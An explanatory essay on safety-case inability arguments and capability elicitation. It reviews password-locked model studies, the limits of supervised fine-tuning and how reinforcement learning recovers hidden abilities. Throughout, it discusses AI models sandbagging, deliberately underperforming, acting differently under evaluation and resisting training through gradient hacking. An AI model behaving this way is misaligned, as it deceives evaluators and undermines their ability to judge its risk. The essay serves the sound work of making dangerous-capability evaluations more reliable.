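# Eliciting Dangerous Capabilities Without Supervised Fine-Tuning, and What the Results Add to a Safety Case

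## The claim that a model cannot do something, and what training on examples leaves open

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. If a model does badly, the company can argue that it is safe to release because it cannot do these kinds of harm. That argument is only as strong as the testing, since a model may do badly because it lacks the capability or because the testers failed to bring it out, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

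Researchers use *elicitation* to mean bringing a model's measured performance up to its real ability, and they call a score below that ability *underelicitation*. Testers can rephrase the prompt, give the model tools, reward its better attempts or alter its internals. The method they have trusted most is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model further to imitate worked examples of the task, known as demonstrations, and then test it again. A model that still fails after this training probably cannot do the task, but whether that evidence is strong enough depends on the argument it has to support.

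### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Safety cases come from older industries. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, lists car making, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, rail and healthcare among them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition in a British military standard, under which the case must hold "for a given application in a given environment". Feakins (2026), who writes from the field of safety assurance, observes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases now appear in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas.

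*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond's owner might believe it is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or because a hired security manager with good judgement vouches that it is safe (deference). An inability argument has to hold with every safeguard removed, as if the developer had published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to alter.

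Clymer and colleagues also give the argument a standard structure. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, works out how people or the model itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable stand-ins for the dangerous activity, so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real thing. The argument also assumes that the model fails the proxies even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably elicits whatever ability the model has, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the adversaries it stands in for. All of these premises are open to doubt. The premise that fine-tuning reliably elicits ability determines whether the test result is evidence of what the model can do today, while the others concern the choice of test and the future.

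*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) separates inability arguments based on direct evidence, where the model fails at the dangerous action itself, from those based on indirect evidence, where it lacks a skill that the action requires, such as strategic planning. Both kinds of argument assume that the model performed as well as it could on the test. Developers often make this assumption, mostly without stating it. According to the AI Security Institute, anyone who cites a capability evaluation to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument.

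### The 2024 cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) was the fullest attempt to write the argument out. It came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and it sets out how a developer would argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. It uses a notation from safety engineering called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which a claim is a statement about the world and an argument is the step that connects it to the evidence supporting it. Most steps either break a broad claim into parts (decomposition) or replace it with a testable claim about something similar (substitution). Each step needs a side-claim, for instance that the parts cover the whole or that the substitute is a fair one. A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim could be false despite its evidence.

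In the numbering, C marks a claim, E evidence and D a defeater. The first digit gives the level, and an x marks a side-claim. Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk (C1.1), then narrow it to conventional attacks (C2.1) and leave novel ones to monitoring after release. They then list risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. Their worked example (C3.1) is that the system cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and a few weeks available. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience.

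A developer need only examine the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot manage these will not manage harder ones. This saves much work, but it assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models.

The proxy tasks come next, with one suite of exercises in discovering vulnerabilities (C4.1) and one in exploiting them (C4.2). The exercises are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system, so a computer can grade the answer at once. C5.1 is the claim that the puzzles predict real skill, and C5.2 is the claim that the pass marks correspond to real levels of attacker. The developer chooses how to run the test, for example fully automatically or with a person helping the model (C6.1 and the other claims at that level), and reports a score at the seventh level (C7.1). That level also includes C7.x, the claim that the evaluators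 did not underelicit the model's capabilities.

The part of the template below C7.x looks like this:

| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| C8.1 | No ordinary ("prosaic") underelicitation: the evaluators tried hard enough |
| C8.2 | No sandbagging: the system did not deliberately underperform |
| C8.x | There are no other important sources of underelicitation (assumed, without evidence) |
| E8.1 | Adherence to outside guidelines on elicitation; audits of the developer's quality management |
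| E8.2 | Monitoring of leaderboards and technical communities for better elicitation methods |
| E8.3 | Supervised fine-tuning on the task |
| D8.1 | Some actors keep their improvements secret |
| D8.2 | Fine-tuning fails to bring out the ability, for example because others have better demonstrations |
| D8.3 | A sudden jump in capability lets a scheming system get round fine-tuning |

Goemans and colleagues tie the amount of effort C8.1 requires to the adversary. They define ordinary underelicitation as effort that falls short of what the threat actor in the risk model could foreseeably manage. Evaluators need relatively little effort to match the data analyst with $1,000, but much more to match a well-resourced state, which might have a budget of up to a billion dollars, private data and purpose-built software. For the state, they need the best known methods: careful prompts, tools such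 as a web browser, software that lets the model work as an agent, and fine-tuning. They should keep refining these on a practice set until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little improvement. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind take a similar view but say they have no stopping rule. More effort will always improve the score somewhat, and they call it an open question how much is appropriate.

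Sandbagging is a different kind of problem because trying harder with ordinary testing methods may not reveal what the model can do. The template relies on fine-tuning to address it. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not evade fine-tuning without an abrupt gain in ability, and that a developer could look for such a gain by tracking how performance grows across successive models in a family.

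So the same evidence, E8.3, supports both C8.1 and C8.2. This is the weak point of this part of the case, since whatever makes fine-tuning fail weakens the support for both claims. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that D8.2 applies to both. For ordinary underelicitation, they suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively low, so that someone else's moderately better method would not matter. A lower threshold helps much less against sandbagging, because the shortfall could be any size. They leave the mitigation for sandbagging to whoever writes a full safety case.

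In 2024 they called sandbagging hypothetical and judged the frontier models of the day very unlikely to be capable of it. They also thought it less relevant to a case that deals only with human misuse. Both judgements now look weaker. By December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) could cite work in which frontier models behaved differently under evaluation and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems. The paper also describes how hidden underperformance could arise without the model scheming. A developer might try to delete dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only hides it, or train away a model's open refusals and leave a less visible kind of underperformance behind. If a malicious user uncovers such an ability, the result is a misuse problem, so hidden underperformance matters even to a case limited to human misuse.

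### Why a low score gives only a lower bound

A model can fail a test that it is able to pass. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. In the paper's example of translating single words from French, the prompt may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

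Put in symbols, let $s(p)$ be the model's score under prompt $p$, let $P$ be the set of all reasonable prompts and $T$ the ones that the testers tried. Then

$$\max_{p \in T} s(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in P} s(p).$$

The best performance anyone has seen from a model matches what it can do only if the testers happened to try one of the best prompts, and they can't tell from a low score whether they did. One success proves that the model has the capability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks it. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from a party who does not know any prompt that brings it out. As an example of this happening unintentionally, they cite earlier research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

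An inability argument has to cover more than possession in this sense. The definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, and someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model. For a model that might leak or be released publicly, $P$ has to include not only prompts but everything else an adversary could do to the model, such as training it further or adding software. The inequality keeps the same form, but its right side can be larger.

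Google DeepMind had argued publicly that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. For each test result, they asked whether it was more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment situations that would call for it. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but listed among its gaps that DeepMind had offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging.

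### Two things an elicited score might bound

Whose use of the model, then, is the test meant to cover? In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes that testers tend to run together because they use the same techniques for both. (Redwood is a non-profit research group on AI risk, and two of its researchers led the work by Greenblatt and colleagues.)

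*Human-bounding* elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. The test team stands in for the adversary, so the argument depends on how their labour and skill compare. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more of both than the lone terrorists who might use a model, but they do not have more than the whole open-source community. No team can stand in for everyone who will ever publish a better method. The bound therefore holds for a deployment that stays fixed. As methods improve, a developer can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if necessary, but only if the weights have been kept secure and unpublished.

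*Generalization-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment if an input triggers behaviour it did not show in testing. Comparing staffing does not help here. The testers have to produce a version of the model at least as dangerous as the real one could turn out to be in deployment, even if the real one was sandbagging throughout testing.

C8.1 and C8.2 closely match the template, with C8.1 mainly a human-bounding claim and C8.2 mainly a generalization-bounding one. A single fine-tuning run can be evidence for either, but a sceptic of C8.1 will ask whether an attacker could have trained the model better, while a sceptic of C8.2 will ask whether the training affected the behaviour that held the model back.

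### How supervised fine-tuning can miss a capability

There is good but limited evidence that fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues tested it on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues cite this work for the claim that a scheming model could not keep its abilities hidden under fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues are more cautious, warning that the method may be unreliable where good demonstrations are lacking.

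According to Redwood Research, the claim that fine-tuning works depends on three steps. A model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on the training examples, the training signal must penalise that underperformance, and the optimisation must then remove it. A capability can go undetected if any of these steps fails, and there is one further gap that they don't cover.

**Demonstrations that are weak or scarce.** Fine-tuning rewards a model for resembling the demonstrations, so a model that could outperform them gets no reward for doing so. Greenblatt and colleagues measured this by training their password-locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The trained models did better than Llama 7B, probably because they could not copy all of its mistakes, but they often stayed far below their performance with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt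 and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber capabilities fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from that evaluation.

Human experts can write better examples because they can spend a week on an action that an agent produces in five minutes. But such examples are expensive, and a developer who can afford only a handful may not have enough to train on. An attacker may also have better examples than the developer. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities.

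Even flawless human demonstrations can teach a model the wrong strategy, because its best strategy may be one that no human would use. Redwood Research reports that language-model agents on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did and worked through large branching trees of written reasoning. An agent trained to work as the experts did might do worse than one left to use its own methods.

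The password experiments showed a small version of this. One task was to explain what is wrong with a faulty piece of code. Models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained on reference explanations never reached the level they showed with the password, however many explanations they saw. When the researchers instead trained them on answers from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate, performance recovered almost completely. Training could therefore bring out the ability, but the reference explanations were the wrong data for it. In a real evaluation, nobody has the right set of answers to compare with, so evaluators would mistake the shortfall for inability.

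The problem also affects the choice of thresholds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which rebuilds the DeepMind scheming case mainly on control measures, lists strategies "with no human analogue" as an open defeater of the inability branch. Comparison with human skill may therefore understate the risk, and the paper finds no alternative threshold.

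**Training that does not carry over to the test.** A developer who trains a model on the test tasks may teach it something it could not do before. Redwood Research gives the example of misbehaving whenever the date 2024 appears in the prompt. A model as old and weak as GPT-2 could probably learn that from examples, so success after training would be little evidence that the model could already do it. The developer can instead train on somewhat different tasks, but the model may then sandbag only on the test tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and collusion is among the test tasks, the training does not address the sandbagging.

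Experiments support this, though the choice of demonstrations matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked all of a model's mathematical ability behind a password, demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others too. Demonstrations from a field they had never locked did little. Taylor and colleagues found the same with models built to underperform selectively. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model, while training on tasks where the models were not underperforming did not. The examples need not match the test questions, but they must come from an area where the model is underperforming, which the tester does not know in advance. Both teams caution that a password is an artificial mechanism and may be easier to undo than a natural one.

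Fine-tuning also differs from the test in a subtler way, because the model predicts someone else's text in fine-tuning but continues its own in the test. A model that can distinguish the two could imitate faithfully in training and underperform in the test. Redwood Research suggests inserting human completions into the model's text at irregular intervals, so that the model cannot predict who wrote the next word.

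Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can fail even when the examples are right, because the optimisation does not work. Clymer and colleagues list this among the ways SFT can fail, along with "gradient hacking", in which a very advanced model would deliberately resist the training. Redwood's essay emphasises more ordinary causes. If a model holds back on only a few of many training tasks, correcting it barely changes the average error that training is meant to reduce, so the behaviour may survive. Some abilities might also arise while a model works through a long task, without ever having come from training on tasks of that length, and training would then be a poor way to elicit them.

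**Fine-tuning does not measure what tools add.** Everything so far concerns ability inside the model, but attackers also use search engines, code interpreters and programs that run the model in a loop. Greenblatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning does not help to estimate the gains from these additions. The gains can be large. Shah and colleagues cite work in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times without retraining the model. The 2026 rebuilding of DeepMind's case treats scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context as an open defeater and rates it "High". Barrett and colleagues had already complained that they could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's argument meant the bare language model or the model with such additions.

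Clymer and colleagues called SFT the gold standard for inability arguments in 2024, and a model's failure after training on good, relevant demonstrations is still strong evidence of inability. But they added that this evidence covers only strategies represented in the training data, a qualification that is easy to leave out when a developer summarises its results. A safety case needs other techniques to cover the remaining strategies.

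### What the other techniques are for

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely, so it needs a grader instead of demonstrations and can strengthen strategies that no human would have shown. Clymer and colleagues, however, regard failed RL as weaker evidence of inability than failed supervised fine-tuning. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. Testers can use it to measure gains that fine-tuning leaves out, particularly if they also allow longer runs and more tries. They can also search directly for a prompt that gets the model to show a capability it has, which an outside tester can do without demonstrations or access to the weights. Internal interventions change weights or activations (the model's intermediate computations) to disrupt sandbagging. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting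 Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports one that matches fine-tuning on purpose-built test models, but it requires an honest reference to copy from, and nobody yet knows how to obtain one for a real-world model.

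## Reinforcement learning tested on models with a known hidden ability

Many tasks are easier to grade than to do. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, or whether a model has found the hidden string in a capture-the-flag puzzle, even if nobody on the test team could have written the program or broken into the system. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only this kind of grader, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs someone to produce good answers first. Roger and Greenblatt, two of the researchers who built the password-locked models, write in a post about that work that developers may turn to RL when good demonstrations are too hard to make.

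RL can only strengthen answers that appear among the model's own attempts, whereas SFT can train on demonstrations of good answers even if the model would never have produced them. That is a good reason to count failed RL as weaker evidence of inability than failed SFT, as Clymer and colleagues do. How much weaker is an empirical question, and testers can study it only on a model they already know is hiding an ability.

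### Building a model with a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by training a capable model on two kinds of example at once. Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi$ for a policy, meaning the way a given model answers. The training set was

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\,y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\;y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

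The model was trained to give a strong model's answers when a password appeared both before and after the problem, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The password was an innocuous sentence stating that the problem was special. In four-fifths of the weak examples, the researchers put a wrong password in the prompt, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish, so that the model had to learn the exact sentence rather than react to any odd text.

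The model's score with the password is the highest score it can reach, which researchers never know in a real evaluation. They can compare it with the score the model reaches when a method doesn't use the password, to see whether the method recovered the whole ability or how far below it falls.

They locked models on four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Source of the weak answers | What counts as correct |
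|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | The program gives the right outputs |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | The solution is right |
| Code critique | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | The explanation of the bug is close to a reference |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | The chosen option is right |

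DeepSeek, Mistral and Pythia are families of openly available models, and the numbers are their sizes in billions of weights. For the critiques, a program measured how similar the model's explanation was to GPT-4's by comparing numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. The researchers set the pass mark after labelling 50 critiques by hand.

Without extra training, the small Pythia models that produced the weak answers often made no meaningful attempt at the task, so the researchers first trained them to imitate the strong model. This was meant to represent a tester who can at least supply poor examples. It also makes RL easier, because the locked models start from something resembling a real attempt.

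Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the baseline for these results. It often needed only one good demonstration to elicit the hidden ability from these models, or a few hundred on MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues then tested reinforcement learning without demonstrations on code, critiques and MATH, using only a grader that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Expert iteration and iterated DPO

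*Expert iteration* is close to ordinary fine-tuning, except that the model writes its own examples. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model, without the password, made one attempt at each of 640 problems.
2. The grader scored the attempts, and the researchers kept the best 64, choosing at random among ties.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those 64 and used the new model for the next round.

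Training ran for 50 rounds of 640 attempts each, or 32,000 in all. If the model solves at least a tenth of the problems, all 64 training examples in a round are correct. If it solves one in a hundred, about six are correct and the other 58 are failures picked at random. The model then trains mostly on its own mistakes, with a slight tilt towards correct answers. That tilt can be enough for it to improve, because a slightly better model finds slightly more correct answers in the next round.

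The other method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. Suppose $y^+$ is the better answer to a problem $x$ and $y^-$ the worse. DPO adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from the reference. The effect is to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In the iterated version, the model gave two answers to each of 1,100 problems. The researchers trained on the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, then repeated the process from the new model, for 12 rounds. Pairs with equal scores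 dropped out, since neither answer was better.

For comparison, Roger and Greenblatt ran two methods that do not sample new answers as the model improves. One was DPO on pairs that all came from the original locked model. The other, filtering, fine-tuned the locked model on the best answers from the small weak model. They regard only the two iterated methods as true RL. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides separate evidence that repeated sampling matters. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model did about as well at first as fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model, and clearly better later. The two models are nearly the same at first, so their answers take time to diverge.

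### What the training recovered

Both iterated methods recovered most of the password performance on code and critiques, as long as the weak answers were good enough to start from. Greenblatt and colleagues plotted the recovery as curves and gave no percentage. A run took about three hours on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with one hour for SFT, so compute was hardly an obstacle. The researchers also tried PPO, an older and more elaborate RL algorithm, and had trouble getting it to work.

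The critique result is the most useful one for an inability argument, because RL closed most of the gap left by SFT on reference explanations. However, the strong critique model, whose answers set the ceiling, was trained with iterated DPO using the same reward, similarity to the reference explanation. RL on the locked model could therefore have reached the ceiling partly by learning the task again rather than by undoing the lock.

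Results were worse on MATH. Pythia 1B is very bad at these problems, and a model that imitates it rarely produces a correct solution, so the training had little to reinforce. The researchers repeated the tests with weak answers from Pythia models of 7 billion, 1 billion and 400 million weights to see how much the starting point mattered. Poorer starting answers slowed the learning and sometimes stopped it.

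In the most extreme test, a locked model put out tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) from one fixed random distribution unless it was given the password. RL could not find good answers from there because it had no successful attempts to build on. SFT still unlocked models of this kind with only slightly more demonstrations than usual, so the ability was present. This control is the clearest evidence that a failed RL run does not mean the ability is missing.

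For the control, Greenblatt and colleagues first tried a model meant to give every token the same probability, but this did not fully hide the ability. They scored models on their single most likely output, so even a tiny leftover preference for the right answer could decide the result. One of the random-output models also scored above chance after a single round of DPO, which surprised them. This may be related to another unexpected result. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on *weak* answers slightly improved it, as though almost any further training weakened the lock. The researchers doubt that this effect explains the RL results, because RL also worked well in settings where the effect was absent.

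Roger and Greenblatt concluded that "the starting model has to be really bad for RL to fail". That is encouraging for a tester, but "really bad" is imprecise.

### How rare a success can be

An answer can be put in numbers for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and which is now among the most common RL algorithms for language models. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to do. GRPO does without it. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

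$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds by luck, earning 1, and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The success then has an advantage of about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces it, while each failure has an advantage of about −0.26.

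If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from the group.

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. A group carries a signal only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}.$$

(For small $p$ this is almost exactly the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, which researchers call pass@16.) Now suppose that a tester trains on 64 problems a step with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts, and that $p$ is the same for every problem:

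| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with a signal per step, out of 64 | Average wait for one such group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 52 | under 1 step |
| 1 in 100 | 9.5 | under 1 step |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | about 1 step |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | about 10 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 1,000 steps |

If the good behaviour turns up unprompted in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, the run starts slowly, but nearly two steps in three include a success to reinforce. At 1 in a million, the tester would probably give up before seeing a single success. The model's best performance could be the same in both cases.

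A model can learn quickly after its first success. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a single hard problem. The model often received zero reward until it succeeded once by chance, and it soon learned to repeat the success. Real problem sets also vary in difficulty, and a few easier problems may yield successes long before the average one does. The table is therefore somewhat pessimistic for mixed problem sets, but not for a task on which the model does uniformly badly.

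A larger run helps only in proportion to its size. The system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 problems a step with 16 attempts each, or 8,192 attempts in total. At a success rate of 1 in a million, that would produce about one success every 120 steps. DAPO also discards problems whose 16 attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. This saves training effort when many problems have mixed results, but it doesn't make a correct attempt more likely. At 1 in a million, filling one batch of 512 problems would take roughly 500 million attempts.

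Both methods that Greenblatt and colleagues used depend on the model producing some correct answers. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, expert iteration would find a correct answer in about half of its rounds, and iterated DPO would have about two usable pairs a round. At 1 in a million, there is only about a 3% chance that either would find even one correct answer in its whole run.

A failed run puts an upper limit on how often the model succeeds by itself, averaged over the problems tested. Suppose a tester runs 100 steps of 1,024 attempts without one success. If the true success rate were above about 3 in 100,000, a run of this size would have less than a 5% chance of producing no successes, so the limit is roughly that rate. The run puts no limit on what the model could do if something made the good behaviour common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL, describes a run in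 which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, and attributes this to a task far beyond the base model. That may well be right, but an ability that surfaced once in a hundred million attempts would have produced the same result.

### Getting the first success

If an elicitation run starts at zero, the tester needs to raise $p$ from one in a million to about one in a thousand before RL can raise it the rest of the way.

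A short stage of SFT before RL can help even when the demonstrations aren't good. Greenblatt and colleagues took models they had locked to the level of Pythia 1B, fine-tuned them on a few answers from the better but still mediocre Pythia 7B, and then ran RL. This helped a great deal, and the models often reached high correctness in fewer steps than with RL alone. They also found that the model with the best validation score after SFT was not the best one to start RL from, and that the tester should end SFT earlier.

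Combining SFT with RL makes up for much of what each method lacks. SFT on mediocre examples tends to leave a model well below its ceiling, and RL makes no progress if the model has almost no chance of succeeding at first, but a mediocre example is enough to get RL started. A red team that can do a dangerous task only badly or in part can therefore still provide useful demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly conclude that simple RL can often elicit answers better than the tester's best demonstration.

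A grader can also give partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), an attempt that meets 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, so rewards can differ within a group even when no attempt fully succeeds. An attempt that breaks anything that worked before earns zero, to stop the model from trading old functions for new ones. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to work in a computer terminal and turned to counting the individual requirements each attempt met, because full successes on many tasks were too rare for the agent to learn from.

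How much partial credit helps depends on how well the model performs before training. Greenblatt and colleagues found that continuous rewards sped up training somewhat without changing the overall results. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result on newer models, with faster early progress but the same final ceiling. Runs with and without partial credit ended with the same outcome on 97% of the training tasks. But a model that already solves most of its tasks has less need for partial credit, because it has plenty of full successes to learn from.

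In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used programming puzzles in a made-up language, which a 4-billion-weight model failed to solve in 128 attempts. When they trained the model using GRPO with a pass/fail reward, its success rate stayed at zero. Partial credit for each test passed led to some early progress, but this levelled off after about 100 steps, with full solutions still below 0.01%. Training succeeded when they used partial credit as a warm-up and then returned to pass/fail. For about 450 further steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its performance rose abruptly to nearly perfect.

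A tester who had stopped at step 400 would have recorded a null result. (The model may have learned something new in this experiment, since nobody had shown that it could solve the puzzles beforehand. The warning about stopping early applies either way.)

Some rewards that look like partial credit contain no new information. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find paths through a branching graph and tried three methods meant for sparse rewards. Two of them score each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success. If no attempt ever succeeds, that chance is zero before and after every step, so the reward is zero too. Training still failed when the researchers estimated the chance with a stronger helper model that could solve the task, even though this produced plenty of non-zero step rewards.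 Partial credit is most useful when it comes from a separate check on unfinished work. For example, a cyber exercise might award points when the model finds the flaw, before it has exploited it.

A flawed grader can also make the model's performance worse. In the continuous-reward experiments on code, Greenblatt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate each program from 1 to 5. The trained model learned faster at first, but its real performance eventually fell because the highest-rated programs were not always correct. A developer who sees an RL run level off needs to know whether the model has reached its limit or is only getting high ratings from a flawed grader.

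In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, the model gradually learned the hard graphs when they mixed in an equal number of easier ones, without changing the algorithm. The choice of easier graph was critical. Graphs with five branches of five nodes worked. Graphs with only two branches taught the model to look down two paths and then commit, and graphs with very short branches taught it to read the answer directly from the list, so neither kind helped with the hard task.

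Qu and colleagues got the opposite result in mathematics. Their model solved fewer hard problems when easy ones were added than when it trained on the hard ones alone, because the training concentrated on problems it could already solve. Adding a closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still improved slowly. The graph task requires a single skill at several levels of difficulty, whereas mathematics problems require many skills, and dangerous-capability tests probably resemble the mathematics problems more. Easier practice tasks are worth trying, but a developer can't assume that training on them will enable the model to do the real task.

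If the model never finds the right approach, a person can suggest it. Roger and Greenblatt note that people may find new behaviours by thinking hard, by trying many different AI systems or by editing a model's answers. Qu and colleagues tested a version of this by giving the model the opening part of a human-written solution and telling it to build on that. They rewarded it only for reaching the right answer and never trained it to imitate the solution. They also kept the original problems, without hints, in the training mix.

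What the model learned with the hints, which were a few lines from someone who understood the problem, carried over to the problems without them. When allowed 16 attempts, it solved 10% more of the hard problems than standard RL did. General methods for making the model's output more varied had failed. Rewarding randomness, for example, made the output steadily more random without making more problems solvable.

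Such help makes a success harder to interpret in an inability argument. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability only if some prompt brings it out without supplying it, and the first half of a solution may supply quite a lot. A model that succeeds after this kind of training may have had the ability already or may have learned it from the hints. But if RL still fails to bring out the ability after the testers have suggested every approach they can think of, the inability claim is stronger than it would be after RL without such help.

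### How far locked models resemble real ones

These results help a safety case only if hidden abilities in real models behave like locked ones, and Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they do. The most serious for RL concerns exploration. Their locked models imitate a weak model that had learned to imitate the strong one, if badly, and this left some trace of the right behaviour for RL to reinforce. A real model that hides an ability, or simply never displays it, might leave no such trace, and would then belong near the bottom of the table above.

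The hidden behaviour is also unusually accessible. The researchers trained each locked model directly on good answers, so it already has the complete good policy and needs only a trigger to use it. A real model might have to combine several skills or reason its way to the behaviour. The researchers therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary failures of elicitation, in which good answers may be far less salient to the model. The lock may also be simpler than anything that arises naturally, since it amounts to one rule about one sentence.

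They did check whether a lock created by light fine-tuning is too easy to break. In a toy task with very small models, they compared such a lock with one present from the start of training. The second lock took two to four times as many demonstrations to undo, though still not many. This test used SFT, however, and there is no matching result for RL.

Roger and Greenblatt take the work as evidence that models mostly cannot sandbag on tasks that people can check, though they expect this to be wrong in general. They also warn that their results may considerably overstate how well RL would work on a scheming model, because a schemer might influence how the training generalises, whereas a password lock does not. For strong guarantees, they would want a red team to be able to retrain the model, within limits, at intervals during the RL run, so that the developer need not assume that the training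 generalises favourably.

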